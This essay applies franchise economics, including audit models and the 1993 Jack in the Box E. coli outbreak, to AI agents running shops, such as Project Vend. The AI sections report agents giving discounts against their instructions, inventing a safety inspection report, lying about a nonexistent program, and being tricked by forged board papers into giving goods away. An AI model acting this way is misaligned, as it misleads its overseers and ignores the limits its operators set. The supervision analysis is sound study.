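A company that owns 15 per cent of its outlets already has good reason to avoid the worst ideas, and owning more makes fairly little difference. McDonald's owns 5 per cent of its American restaurants and collects about 14 cents in rent and royalties per dollar of franchisees' sales. At those rates, it would gain from a change that raised sales equally at every restaurant, even if each restaurant spent almost $3.66 for every extra dollar of sales. Franchisees who complain that head office is careless with their money may therefore have a point.

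In practice a franchisor can't go that far, because franchisees would resist or leave, and the model allows for such a limit. The restraint also works only if the company must follow the same rules as its franchisees. Kranz and Lewin-Solomons looked at contracts in American fast food and found that chains with more company outlets made stronger commitments to follow the same rules. The relationship held after they controlled for the chain's size, age and main product. The model predicts this, although a chain that owns many outlets may simply find such a promise easier to make.

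In *Innovation and Authority in Franchise Systems*, Lewin-Solomons also discusses a model of how the mix of outlets affects franchisees' influence. It predicts that franchisees have moderate power in chains with many company-owned outlets, and either very little or a great deal in chains with few.

### Inspecting only some of the outlets

A mixed chain also has to decide which outlets to inspect. In Pénard and colleagues' model, each outlet is in a separate market where demand depends partly on luck. The outlet's operator knows how good the market is, but head office doesn't. An outlet's sales are eV, where V is the most it could sell in that market and e is the operator's effort, from 0 to 1.

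Suppose V is $600,000 in a poor market and $1 million in a good one. A salaried manager in a good market can work at e = 0.6, sell $600,000 and blame the market. A franchisee keeps most of the revenue from his sales, so in the model he always works at full effort. But he can sell $1 million and report $600,000, saving him $20,000 at a 5 per cent royalty.

Head office can catch a franchisee who underreports his sales with an audit, which costs money. If he then has to pay the $20,000 he owes and a penalty of $60,000, he no longer gains by lying once the chance of an audit reaches one in four. Nobody gains by reporting more than he sold, so head office need not audit the outlets that report $1 million. In a franchised chain of 1,000 outlets, half of them in poor markets, 125 audits would be enough to keep everyone honest.

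When sales can take any value in a range, Pénard and colleagues find that the chain should inspect only outlets that report sales below a threshold and tolerate a little cheating above it. With a threshold of $900,000, a franchisee who sold $950,000 could safely report $900,000 and keep $2,500 in royalties. Stopping him would cost the chain more than it gained. The threshold can differ for company outlets, where the chain is looking for managers who don't try hard enough. The idea comes from a model in which competition authorities may do best to ignore price-fixing that does little harm.

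The model gives a good reason to inspect some outlets more than others, but sales are often a poor way to choose them. The model covers effort and unreported sales, while much of what field consultants look for is dirt and unsafe food. A busy motorway restaurant that reuses its frying oil may have the highest sales in the region, and under this rule no inspector would visit it. Chains such as Domino's can also track sales through the shop's computer, which makes under-reporting easier to detect without an audit.

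The model also assumes that luck in one market is unrelated to luck in another. But outlets often share a town, a season and a local employer, so the same luck can affect several of them. If four restaurants in a town report growing sales and the fifth reports a fall, head office has a reason to visit the fifth, even if that restaurant sells more than most of the chain. A company-owned outlet is a particularly useful comparison because head office can see its costs as well as its sales.

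### A stage of growth or a lasting choice

Some researchers regard the mix as a stage that chains pass through. Baker and Dant (2008), in *Stable Plural Forms in Franchise Systems*, trace this idea to Oxenfeldt and Kelly, who expected successful chains to end up owning all their outlets. Gallini and Lutz (1992) expected the opposite. In their model, a young chain owns outlets to prove to potential franchisees that the business is profitable, and needs to own fewer outlets once they believe it.

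Francine Lafontaine and Kathryn Shaw tested these predictions with data on American and Canadian franchisors from 1980 to 1997. They found that the company-owned share dropped steeply in a chain's first seven or eight years and then changed very little. The initial drop is expected, because a chain owns all its outlets until it sells its first franchise. Afterwards, chains kept the mix stable as they opened and closed outlets of both kinds. The average company-owned share settled at about 15 per cent, which suggests that most chains were not moving towards owning all or none of their outlets.

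The data cover a long period but are incomplete. Spranger notes that 1,461 of the 4,842 chains appear in only one year, and that only 41 were in business throughout. He followed a group of 362 American chains from 1992 to 2002. In 53 per cent of them, the franchised share stayed within about three percentage points, but these chains franchised about 97 per cent of their outlets on average, so most had very little mix to preserve. Of the rest, twice as many increased the franchised share as reduced it.

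Large chains have shifted towards franchising. McDonald's ran about 21 per cent of its restaurants in 1995 and runs 5 per cent now, and Burger King's owner is aiming for 1 per cent. Together, these figures are strong evidence against the idea that mature chains buy back their franchises, but weaker evidence that each chain has a right mix of company-owned and franchised outlets and keeps to it.

The other rival explanation is that a chain decides separately whether to franchise each outlet, for example by franchising the distant ones, and the mix is the result. Such a chain would still have a steady overall share if it kept opening outlets in the same kinds of places. *Plural Form in Franchising* offers a theoretical model in which a mix can be best even when all the sites are alike. So differences between sites aren't necessary for a mix, but the earlier research on distance leaves little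 doubt that they matter.

The sites of outlets alone do not easily explain why similar businesses own such different shares of their outlets. According to LaPlante, Hertz owned 66 per cent of its car rental outlets and Dollar 2 per cent, while Pizza Hut owned 50 per cent and Shakey's Pizza 7 per cent. Lafontaine and Shaw found that chains that spent heavily on advertising owned more of their outlets. They concluded that a company with a valuable brand wants more direct control because it has more to lose from free riding. Owning more outlets may also lead a company to advertise more, since it keeps all the extra profit that advertising brings to the outlets it owns.

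Some chains end up with a mix through mergers rather than by choice. Cliquet and Pénard describe how French retail mergers in the late 1990s left Carrefour, which was used to running its own shops, with hundreds of franchisees. Its Champion supermarket chain had more than 500 franchisees and about as many company-owned stores, and the franchisees' disputes with the company tended to end up in court.

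## The 1993 Jack in the Box E. coli outbreak

In September 1992 Foodmaker, the parent company of the hamburger chain Jack in the Box, ran 720 of the chain's restaurants and franchisees ran 435, according to Foodmaker's annual report for 1994. That winter the chain's hamburgers infected hundreds of people in the western United States with E. coli O157:H7, a dangerous strain of a common gut bacterium. The chain's own cooking instructions contributed to the outbreak, which killed four children.

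### How investigators found the source

E. coli O157:H7 lives in the intestines of healthy cattle and can get onto meat during slaughter. Most patients recover in about a week. Between 2 and 7 per cent develop haemolytic uraemic syndrome, which can cause kidney failure, according to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's 1993 report *Multistate Outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Infections from Hamburgers*.

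On 13 January 1993 a doctor told Washington's state health department about a cluster of children with this syndrome. Investigators compared the first 16 patients with friends of the same age from the same neighbourhoods. Twelve of the patients had recently eaten at Jack in the Box, and none of the friends had (Bell, Goldoft, Griffin and colleagues, 1994, *A Multistate Outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7—Associated Bloody Diarrhea*). The chain began recalling its patties on 18 January. Laboratories later found the outbreak strain in 11 lots of patties that the supplier, Vons, had made on 19 and 20 November.

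The CDC gave these figures in its 1993 report:

| State | Cases | Patients in hospital | Haemolytic uraemic syndrome | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 477 | 144 | 30 | 3 |
| Nevada | 58 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| California | 34 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| Idaho | 14 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The states used different definitions of a case, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Later counts were higher, at 501 cases in Washington and more than 700 in total. Half of the Washington patients in the first count were seven or younger, and about one in ten had probably caught the infection from another person. Food Safety News (2013) reports that 73 restaurants were involved.

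Washington found the source quickly because it required doctors and laboratories to report these infections. In San Diego, a child had died in December, but four of the first nine patients there had eaten at Jack in the Box and four at another chain. Laboratories in Las Vegas were not using the test that identifies the strain. The CDC thought the other three states might have missed the outbreak if Washington had not found the link.

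The restaurants had little chance of noticing that the patties were making customers ill. The recall recovered 272,672 patties, about a fifth of the suspect ones, leaving roughly 1.1 million unrecovered. There was about one reported case for every 1,900 of those unrecovered patties. A restaurant could sell hundreds of them a day for most of a week without causing a reported case, and customers who fell ill would usually do so days later, at home.

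### Two minutes on the grill

Jack in the Box cooked its regular patties for two minutes. The federal guideline was an internal temperature of 140°F (60°C), but Washington State required 155°F (68°C) from 1 May 1992, after an earlier outbreak from undercooked beef.

The two-minute rule did not reliably meet either standard. Beth Bell and colleagues report that ten of 16 regular hamburgers cooked according to the chain's policy stayed below 140°F. The sample was small, so the true share of undercooked hamburgers could have been anywhere from about a third to five-sixths, but even a third would be far too many.

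Foodmaker's figures were more favourable. Robert Nugent, the president of Jack in the Box, said that its Washington restaurants cooked hamburgers to an average of about 152°F, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jack in the Box Admits Not Following Rule* (1993). But an average is the wrong measure, because a customer's safety depends on the temperature of the particular hamburger they eat. If temperatures followed a bell curve around 152°F with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, about 62 per cent of hamburgers would fall below the Washington standard and 12 per cent below the federal one.

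At least one employee had noticed the problem. In June 1992 a shift leader in Arlington, Washington, wrote to head office in San Diego that regular patties should cook longer because "they don't get done and we have customer complaints". Head office sent her a pen with a highlighter and looked into the suggestion. *Publisher's Platform* (2013), a Food Safety News column by Bill Marler, a lawyer for victims of the outbreak, quotes the eventual reply. Head office wrote that two minutes was appropriate given that grill temperatures varied between 350 and 400°F, and that patties became tough if cooked longer. It also told the restaurant to check its grill temperature and make sure staff were using the proper procedures.

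The differences in temperature between grills were a reason to change the rule. A single cooking time has to be long enough for the coolest grill in the chain, even if it makes the meat tougher on the hottest. The alternative is for each restaurant to measure the temperature of the meat and adjust the time, as McDonald's did.

Accounts of the tests behind the reply differ. *Jack In The Box Ignored Safety Rules* (Porterfield and Berliant, 1995), a newspaper report based on court documents, states that none of the test hamburgers reached 140°F. Marler writes that some reached 155°F on newer grills, while those on older grills often stayed at 140°F or below. A Foodmaker spokeswoman said that an intern had done the tests and that other researchers at the company could not confirm the results. That was a reason to repeat the tests carefully, but head office instead used the results to reject the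 suggestion.

After the outbreak the chain added 15 seconds to the cooking time, according to Marler. Even in a restaurant where the grill limited how many hamburgers the kitchen could make, this would have reduced output by only a ninth.

### What head office knew about the Washington rule

Nugent told shareholders in February 1993 that a county health department had sent Foodmaker a memo about the new rule in May 1992 and the same memo to a Tacoma restaurant in September. He said neither copy had come to the attention of "appropriate management" until that week. He also told a Senate subcommittee that the company had not been aware of the rule.

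In depositions that Porterfield and Berliant describe, Foodmaker employees later gave a different account. They said that staff handed out the memo and discussed it at a head-office meeting on 21 May 1992. The head of quality assurance for hamburgers was there, as was Ken Dunkley, the vice-president whose job was to track new regulations and put them into practice. Another executive recalled that the quality head "may have said that it's only one state".

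The victims' lawyers chose which documents to file, and Foodmaker said they did so to push up the settlements. The remark about one state also comes from a hesitant memory of a much earlier meeting. But two food technologists independently remembered the discussion, and Nugent confirmed that the memo arrived. It is fairly clear that the managers responsible for cooking standards knew about the rule, whether or not Nugent did.

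It is less clear that anyone deliberately decided to break the law. The managers may have assumed the federal guideline was enough, or meant to return to the matter later. Either way, the cooking time stayed the same for more than eight months.

### Who ran the restaurants

There is little evidence that franchisees were saving time at the grill, as the research on free riding might suggest. Most of the cases were in Washington, where Foodmaker ran all but ten of the 64 restaurants in July 1993, according to The Seattle Times' *Customers' Fears Ease, But Jack In The Box Still Hurting* (1993). The newspaper named Joe Zacher as the state's only franchisee. In February the Los Angeles Times had mentioned another owner with restaurants in Washington, so the January figures may have been slightly different.

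There appears to be no published count of how many of the 73 restaurants were run by franchisees. Idaho and Nevada allow a rough comparison, because in October 1994 the company ran all five restaurants in Idaho and franchisees ran all 21 in Nevada. If the same was true during the outbreak, each state had just under three cases per restaurant. This does not prove that ownership made no difference, because Nevada used a broader definition of a case and nobody knows how many contaminated patties each restaurant received. But the company supplied the beef and set the cooking time for both kinds of restaurant.

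Head office was mainly responsible for the mistake, but franchisees suffered heavily from the damage to the brand, and head office had no inspector of its own to answer to. Sales fell by 40 per cent across the chain immediately after the outbreak, although only about 6 per cent of restaurants were involved. One franchisee with 52 restaurants said he laid off about 200 people. In July a group of 85 franchisees sued Foodmaker for failing to ensure that the meat was safe, and the company set aside $44.5 million in 1993 for settlements with franchisees and related costs.

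### Four ways a procedure can fail

People can be harmed because a procedure is wrong, because nobody follows a good one, because a rule changes and the manual doesn't, or because a hazard arrives from outside. The evidence for these four failures at Jack in the Box is uneven:

| Failure | Evidence in this case | Could an audit against the manual find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The standard was wrong | Strong: hamburgers cooked by the chain's own rule stayed below 140°F | No |
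| Outlets did not follow a good standard | Weak: some grills may have been too cool, and busy staff may have rushed | Yes |
| A new rule never reached the manual | Strong: Washington's standard changed in May 1992 and the cooking time did not | No |
| The hazard came from upstream of every outlet | Conclusive: patties from the same lots went to all four states | Only if the manual requires checks on deliveries |

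The evidence that outlets broke the chain's own rules is weak, partly because undercooked meat looks the same whatever caused it. In 1992 a customer in Lakewood, Washington, complained that his hamburger was raw in the middle and that the replacement was raw too. The cook may have taken both off the grill early, or may have followed the procedure and cooked both for exactly two minutes on a grill that was too cool. In its reply to the shift leader, head office assumed that the restaurant was probably at fault, as people who write a procedure are inclined to do.

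An audit checks whether staff follow the manual. If a grill needs 140 seconds to make a patty safe but the manual specifies 120, a worker can pass the audit while serving dangerous food, or get a violation for cooking the patty long enough. Something close to this happened in Arlington, where the shift leader told Porterfield and Berliant that she usually left hamburgers on the grill for longer than the timer required. She didn't know about the bacterium, but she would not serve raw meat. Stricter enforcement of the manual would have made her hamburgers less safe.

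A change in the law is just as hard for such an audit to detect. Until the end of April 1992, Washington restaurants could legally serve hamburgers heated to 145°F. On 1 May the required temperature rose, but an inspector using the same form would have given a restaurant that still heated its hamburgers to 145°F the same score as the day before.

More inspections would not have helped, because frequent visits help to catch a fault only if it counts as a fault on the inspection form. By 1994 most Jack in the Box restaurants received at least six full inspections and 26 limited reviews a year. At that rate, the 64 restaurants in Washington would receive more than 2,000 visits a year.

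Local health inspectors could find the problem because they checked the food against the law. In the months before the outbreak, they found undercooked hamburgers in two Washington counties and told the restaurants about the 155°F rule. But the people they told presumably couldn't change a cooking time set in San Diego. To catch a missed rule, a chain needs to inspect head office as well as the restaurants. Someone independent of Dunkley's department could have checked which page of the manual had changed because of each new regulation.

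### Contamination before the meat arrived

*Lessons from a large outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7 infections* (1999) reports tests on 76 samples of recalled beef. The typical patty contained about 67 of the bacteria and the worst about 675, and the paper concludes that fewer than 700 could make a person ill. That is too few to see, smell or taste.

Grinding had mixed meat from many animals. The CDC concluded that the meat had probably come from six slaughter plants, five of them American and one Canadian. It traced the American cattle to farms and auctions in six states, but could not identify a specific plant or farm as the source of the contamination. If one carcass in 100 is contaminated and a batch contains meat from 50 carcasses, the chance that the batch contains some contaminated meat is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent.

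Foodmaker did have a standard for its beef supplier, Vons, which had agreed in 1982 to test the beef for E. coli in general. The limit was three colonies per 100 grams. The shipment of 19 November had 430, and one from the week before had more than twice as many. Half of the shipments sampled in the previous five months had exceeded the limit. According to Vons employees' depositions, Vons never told Foodmaker about these results, though the contract required it to.

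Porterfield and Berliant report that most experts thought the limit was unattainable. If so, the standard was both bad and unenforced. When half of all deliveries fail a test, people soon stop treating a failure as a warning. A higher limit that Vons could usually meet might have made the November results stand out. The general test was also only a rough guide to the presence of the dangerous strain, although tests on the recalled beef did find an association between the two.

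Bert Bartleson, who led the state's investigation of the restaurants, said nobody would have fallen ill if the restaurants had met Washington's cooking standard. Proper cooking would certainly have prevented most of the cases, but perhaps not all, because a worker who handles a raw patty and then a bun can transfer enough bacteria to infect someone.

### The repair under David Theno

In 1993 Foodmaker hired David Theno, a food safety consultant, to find out what had gone wrong and prevent it from happening again. He used hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), a method NASA had used to make food safe for astronauts. A company using HACCP lists what could make the food dangerous at each stage, then picks out the stages where it can prevent or reduce the danger. For each of these stages it sets a measurable limit and decides who will take the measurement and what they must do if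 the food fails. It also decides how to check that the whole system works.

Kesler's *Looking Back* (2023) describes how Theno applied this at Jack in the Box. Kesler worked for Theno and plainly admired him, so the account may be generous, but it is specific about the changes. Grill workers had to use tongs instead of their hands to separate and lay out the frozen patties, up to 12 at a time. They had to turn each patty once more at the end and check that it was no longer pink. Managers recorded several times a day whether staff were doing this, and staff also measured the temperatures of the grill and cooked patties.

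McDonald's had dealt with undercooking partly through equipment. In 1982 the same strain had made at least 47 people ill in Michigan and Oregon, and evidence linked the illnesses to McDonald's hamburgers. The company called the link a possible statistical anomaly but hired a microbiologist, who recommended clamshell grills. Jack in the Box could not afford such grills in 1993, so Theno relied more on people. Temperature readings were the more important check because a patty's colour does not reliably show whether it is safe.

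These temperature readings could expose a wrong cooking time. If a patty is too cool after a worker has followed every instruction, that is evidence that the instructions are wrong. But the temperature limit itself still has to be right. The federal Food Code now requires restaurants to cook ground beef to 155°F for 17 seconds, according to the CDC's *Ground Beef Handling*. A restaurant that checked every patty against the old 140°F limit would have recorded unsafe patties as safe.

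Bartleson, an official who had severely criticized the company, said in 1995 that the chain's hamburgers were reaching 180°F and called the company a "model citizen".

### Testing suppliers and changing federal policy

Theno also wanted suppliers to test for E. coli O157:H7 in both the meat they received and the raw patties they made. Few beef-grinding companies were willing, but Texas American and CTI Foods agreed. They had to define and track separate lots so that, after a positive test, they would know which patties to hold back and where the meat had come from.

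Testing can't prove that a lot is safe. If one patty in 100 is contaminated and a laboratory tests 60 chosen at random, there is a 55 per cent chance that all 60 will be clean. Kesler explains that the chain did reject contaminated meat, but tested mainly to learn where contamination entered and improve that stage. Theno had done something similar with poultry, where better control of slaughter cut the share of chilled carcasses with salmonella from 35 per cent to 1 or 2 per cent.

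He shared the programme with competing chains because he thought no company should gain an advantage from food safety. Sharing it also made commercial sense, since an outbreak at one hamburger chain can make people avoid all of them. McDonald's had improved its own restaurants after 1982 with much less publicity. If the earlier outbreaks had been better known, managers at Jack in the Box would have had more reason to take an undercooked patty seriously, though nobody can tell whether the chain would have changed its cooking time.

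The federal government also changed its policy in 1994, when the Department of Agriculture classed E. coli O157:H7 as an adulterant in ground beef (Marler Blog, 2022). This meant companies could not lawfully sell raw ground beef containing it. Before then, the cook had been the main defence against it. The department also began testing ground beef at plants and shops. In 2002 fewer than one in 100 samples from grinding plants were positive, according to Food Safety Magazine's *E. coli O157:H7 Intervention for Use at Retail Level*.

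In 1996 the department required meat and poultry plants to adopt HACCP. Its inspectors had traditionally examined carcasses by eye, which can't reveal bacteria. Some plants also had detailed, department-approved procedures. Kesler, who worked at the food company Hormel that year, recalls that if a procedure called for 60 cans of chili in an incubator and the inspector counted 59, he or she would report a deficiency. Under the new rule, plants wrote their own plans and inspectors checked that the plants followed them. This made it easier for a plant to correct a bad procedure, but an inspector who checks only whether the plant follows its plan can still miss a hazard that the plan leaves out.

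### Raw onions at McDonald's in 2024

In the autumn of 2024, McDonald's had another outbreak of E. coli O157:H7. The CDC counted 104 cases in 14 states, including one death. Investigators identified slivered raw onions on Quarter Pounders as the likely source, and the supplier, Taylor Farms, recalled onions from its Colorado Springs plant.

Jack in the Box restaurants cooked the contaminated beef, and a longer cooking time would have protected most customers. The slivered onions on a McDonald's Quarter Pounder are served raw, so if they arrive contaminated, a customer could fall ill even if the worker grilled the patty perfectly, washed his hands, kept the onions cold and added the right amount. Of the four failures, the upstream hazard alone is enough to explain such a case, and retraining the restaurant's staff would not prevent it.

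Suppliers can reduce the danger by keeping animal waste and dirty water away from the crop, washing the onions and cleaning their equipment, but none of these steps kills bacteria as reliably as cooking. Testing helps least when contamination is rare. If one serving in 100,000 could make someone ill, a laboratory that tested 1,000 servings would have a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing, yet a chain that sold a million would make about ten people ill.

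A chain could also cook the onions, though customers would notice. It could buy from more suppliers so that a bad batch reaches fewer restaurants, but it would then have more plants to inspect.

Once the onions were in the restaurants, the best remaining protection was to withdraw them quickly. McDonald's stopped selling Quarter Pounders in about a fifth of its American restaurants. When it brought them back, it left out the slivered onions in restaurants the Colorado plant had supplied. Withdrawing the onions was much easier than finding a fault in thousands of separate kitchens, because the company knew which restaurants had received them and which sandwich they went on.

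## An AI shopkeeper in several locations: Project Vend

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put an AI agent, a program that can take a long series of actions by itself, in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. It ran the experiment, Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses. The agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude model nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people carried the goods and filled the shelves. Anthropic later added shops in New York and London.

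### A shop with few procedures

The first shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius, the agent that ran it, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. In the part of the instructions that Willison (2025) reproduces, Anthropic told Claudius to make a profit by selling popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. That part also includes a rough limit on stock, but no method for setting prices. In Mintzberg's terms, Anthropic standardized the output and left most of the process to the agent.

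Claudius lost money. When employees began ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, then sold them at a loss. It passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru that it could have bought online for $15. Customers also talked it into discounts and free goods. One pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were 99 per cent of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

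### Checks before every offer

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company ran Claudius on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave it better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, keep records of customers and orders, and collect payment before ordering. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before making an offer. Its offers generally had higher prices and longer waits as a result, but they were more realistic.

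Anthropic counts the required checks among the most useful changes. They addressed a mistake that Claudius was unlikely to notice. If it guesses that a cube costs $40 when the real cost is $60, a price of $50 looks profitable. The checks serve much the same purpose as the temperature test for McDonald's patties.

Weeks with a loss became rare as the second phase went on, but it is hard to tell how much the checks contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and number of shops over the same few months. Anthropic also acknowledges that employees, who had spent months trying to trick Claudius, were getting tired of pressing it for discounts. It could have tested the checks by requiring them in London but not in New York, for example. It published only combined profits, so it is also unclear whether the same instructions worked equally well in each city.

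### A supervisor built on the same model

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, partly to stop it from giving so much away. The manager was a second agent named Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. After Cash started, Claudius gave about 80 per cent fewer discounts and half as many free items.

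However, Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It refused more than 100, which implies more than 800 approvals. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Refunding one item loses as much revenue as discounting four items of the same price by 25 per cent, so the fall in discounts may have saved the shop much less than it seems.

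The mistakes that both agents made are better evidence that Cash was a poor supervisor than its high approval rate, since most of the requests could have been reasonable. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Another employee then told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Cash also made arithmetic mistakes. In one message it gave a revenue target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, but understated the remaining gap by $63.55. Some nights the two agents talked until morning, exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

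Anthropic concluded that Cash had not helped much and might even have hindered the business. It noted that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as one would expect from two agents running on the same model. A McDonald's field consultant and a franchisee may have learned from the same manual, but they differ in experience and interests.

A third agent, Clothius, was more successful. It designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. Custom goods may also be easier to sell at a profit, since customers can't find the same T-shirt cheaper elsewhere. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, though this became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them in-house.

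### Forged board papers in a newsroom

In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal tested both versions of the shop in its newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists could talk to Claudius. One reporter sent the first version more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a day of free goods. Another made up a company rule and accused Claudius of breaking it, and Claudius cut all its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

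The second version, with the newer model and Cash in charge, resisted the journalists for a while. Then the first reporter produced forged board papers saying that Cash's authority and all sales for profit were suspended. Claudius told Cash, and after the two discussed it, Cash accepted the change and everything became free again. A rule that only Andon Labs staff could confirm a change of management would probably have stopped this trick, though the journalists might have found another.

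Few ordinary customers would forge board minutes to get free crisps, so the test measured resistance to fraud more than everyday shopkeeping. Anthropic also said that the model in the experiment had fewer safeguards than the models its customers use.

### Comparison with a franchised outlet

Andon Labs had been running similar machines in the offices of several AI and related companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, which had used six different models and sold more than $14,000 of goods in total. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit. The report explains how the company supervised them, which allows a comparison with a McDonald's restaurant:

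| | Franchised McDonald's restaurant | AI-run shops in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the procedure | The franchisor, in detailed manuals | Anthropic and Andon Labs, at first in brief instructions, later with required checks |
| Who inspected | Field consultants and outside inspectors, a few times a year | Andon Labs staff and other AI agents, nearly all the time |
| What counted as a breach | Any departure from a written standard | Breaking an instruction, but also any harmful or unintended behaviour |
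| What happened after a breach | Coaching, another inspection and, in rare cases, termination | Staff blocked or cancelled the order, reminded the agent of its goal, or changed its instructions or tools |

Andon Labs could observe far more than a field consultant can. Its staff read almost every conversation with customers, which was practical only because there were so few machines. Other agents searched the messages for misconduct as they came in, but they saw only short stretches at a time and often couldn't tell whether a statement was true. Another model periodically reviewed longer stretches of the records.

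Agents commonly gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to. Anthropic and Andon Labs both thought the models were too eager to please because their makers had trained them as helpful assistants. A rule that requires an agent to look up a price may be easier to enforce than one that forbids discounts, because the agent can look up a price without disappointing a customer.

The agents' own reports were also unreliable. Andon Labs asked one agent, running on a small OpenAI model, for its latest monthly safety inspection report. No such report existed, so the agent made one up, dated 31 July 2025, claiming that there were no fire hazards and that somebody had already fixed minor wear on the cabinet hinges. A franchisee can falsify a cleaning record too, so a careful inspector in either kind of shop will compare the records with independent evidence.

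The most reliable safeguard was requiring a person to approve every purchase. Someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through. In a restaurant, by contrast, the customer has usually eaten the food before an inspector could object to it.

Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal often helped, much as a field consultant's coaching might. A threat of termination was less effective in one case. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled Amazon shopping baskets, and an employee warned that he might replace its model or shut it down for lying. The agent promised to stop using the program but never admitted that it didn't exist. This is only one conversation, but the threat gave the agent no obvious financial reason to comply because, unlike a franchisee, it had no future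 profits to lose.

### A forgotten staff handbook

The models in both phases of Project Vend are now more than a year old, and Andon Labs has moved on to larger businesses. In June 2026 its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said that after six months the vending machine at Anthropic was doing so well it had become "a bit boring", and he doubted that people could do much better. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked a newer agent, Vendo, to buy conference supplies. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, which suggests some progress since the forged board papers. But it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference.

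In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, although Andon Labs legally employs them. Accounts differ on which Claude model Luna used in August. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) names Sonnet 4.6, while *A real-life Terminator* (The Star, 2026) names Opus 4.8.

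Here the agent, Luna, wrote part of the procedure itself. Under its staff handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, the warning would have been due after about four shifts. But the handbook was no longer in Luna's working memory, and according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17.

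Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna first suggested a formal warning and then recommended dismissal, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The company then replayed the situation with other models and said the most advanced ones would have reached the same decision. Andon Labs had hinted at the answer in its question to Luna, so the case is weak evidence of what Luna would have decided on its own.

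Petersson thought a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner. That may be true, but human supervisors can also tolerate breaches for a long time, as McDonald's did with Raymond Dayan in Paris. McDonald's, unlike the agent, knew what its standards were. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, the agent makes most decisions itself and consults "the Board" when it meets a broken tool, a missing capability or a strategic uncertainty. This arrangement can't catch a forgotten rule, because an agent that has lost the handbook has no reason to ask about it.

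By August, Andon Market had made sales but no profit. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), citing a report by the news site SFGate, described the store as having no customers and losing money fast. That same month, Andon Labs announced that it was opening up its platform.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, run by an agent called Mona on Google's Gemini model. People make and serve the coffee. Mona's instructions were brief, like those for the first vending machine. It was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got permits for outdoor seating. Petersson said the café also passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

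Mona was much worse at ordering supplies. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and that on some days it ordered bread too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

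Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that Mona forgot past orders once they fell outside its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. If so, a required check could help here too, with Mona reading a list of the café's equipment, current stock and recent orders before each purchase.

Better ordering alone is unlikely to save the café. It took in about $5,700 in its first few weeks, or roughly $200 a day. By November, most days brought fewer than ten purchases, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Unless the average purchase was more than $20, sales had fallen, perhaps because the novelty had worn off. On many days, running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more. A human manager might also have failed at the same site, and Andon Labs could test this by having a person run a similar café.

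## Written procedures and inspection for many copies of an AI agent

Andon Labs could read almost everything its shop agents wrote because it had only a few shops. A company that ran the same agent in 5,000 places would be in much the same position as McDonald's, and might try the same methods. It would write a procedure, give it to every copy of the agent (each running instance with the same model and instructions), inspect some of the copies and correct any problems it found.

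These methods rest on several assumptions. A chain can pass on its procedure with little loss, and outlets mostly follow it. The outlets an inspector visits are fairly representative of the rest. Some outlets that break the rules discover something useful, and fear of losing the franchise stops most owners from breaking the important rules. These assumptions are only roughly true of restaurants. For copies of an agent, some are closer to the truth and others are badly wrong.

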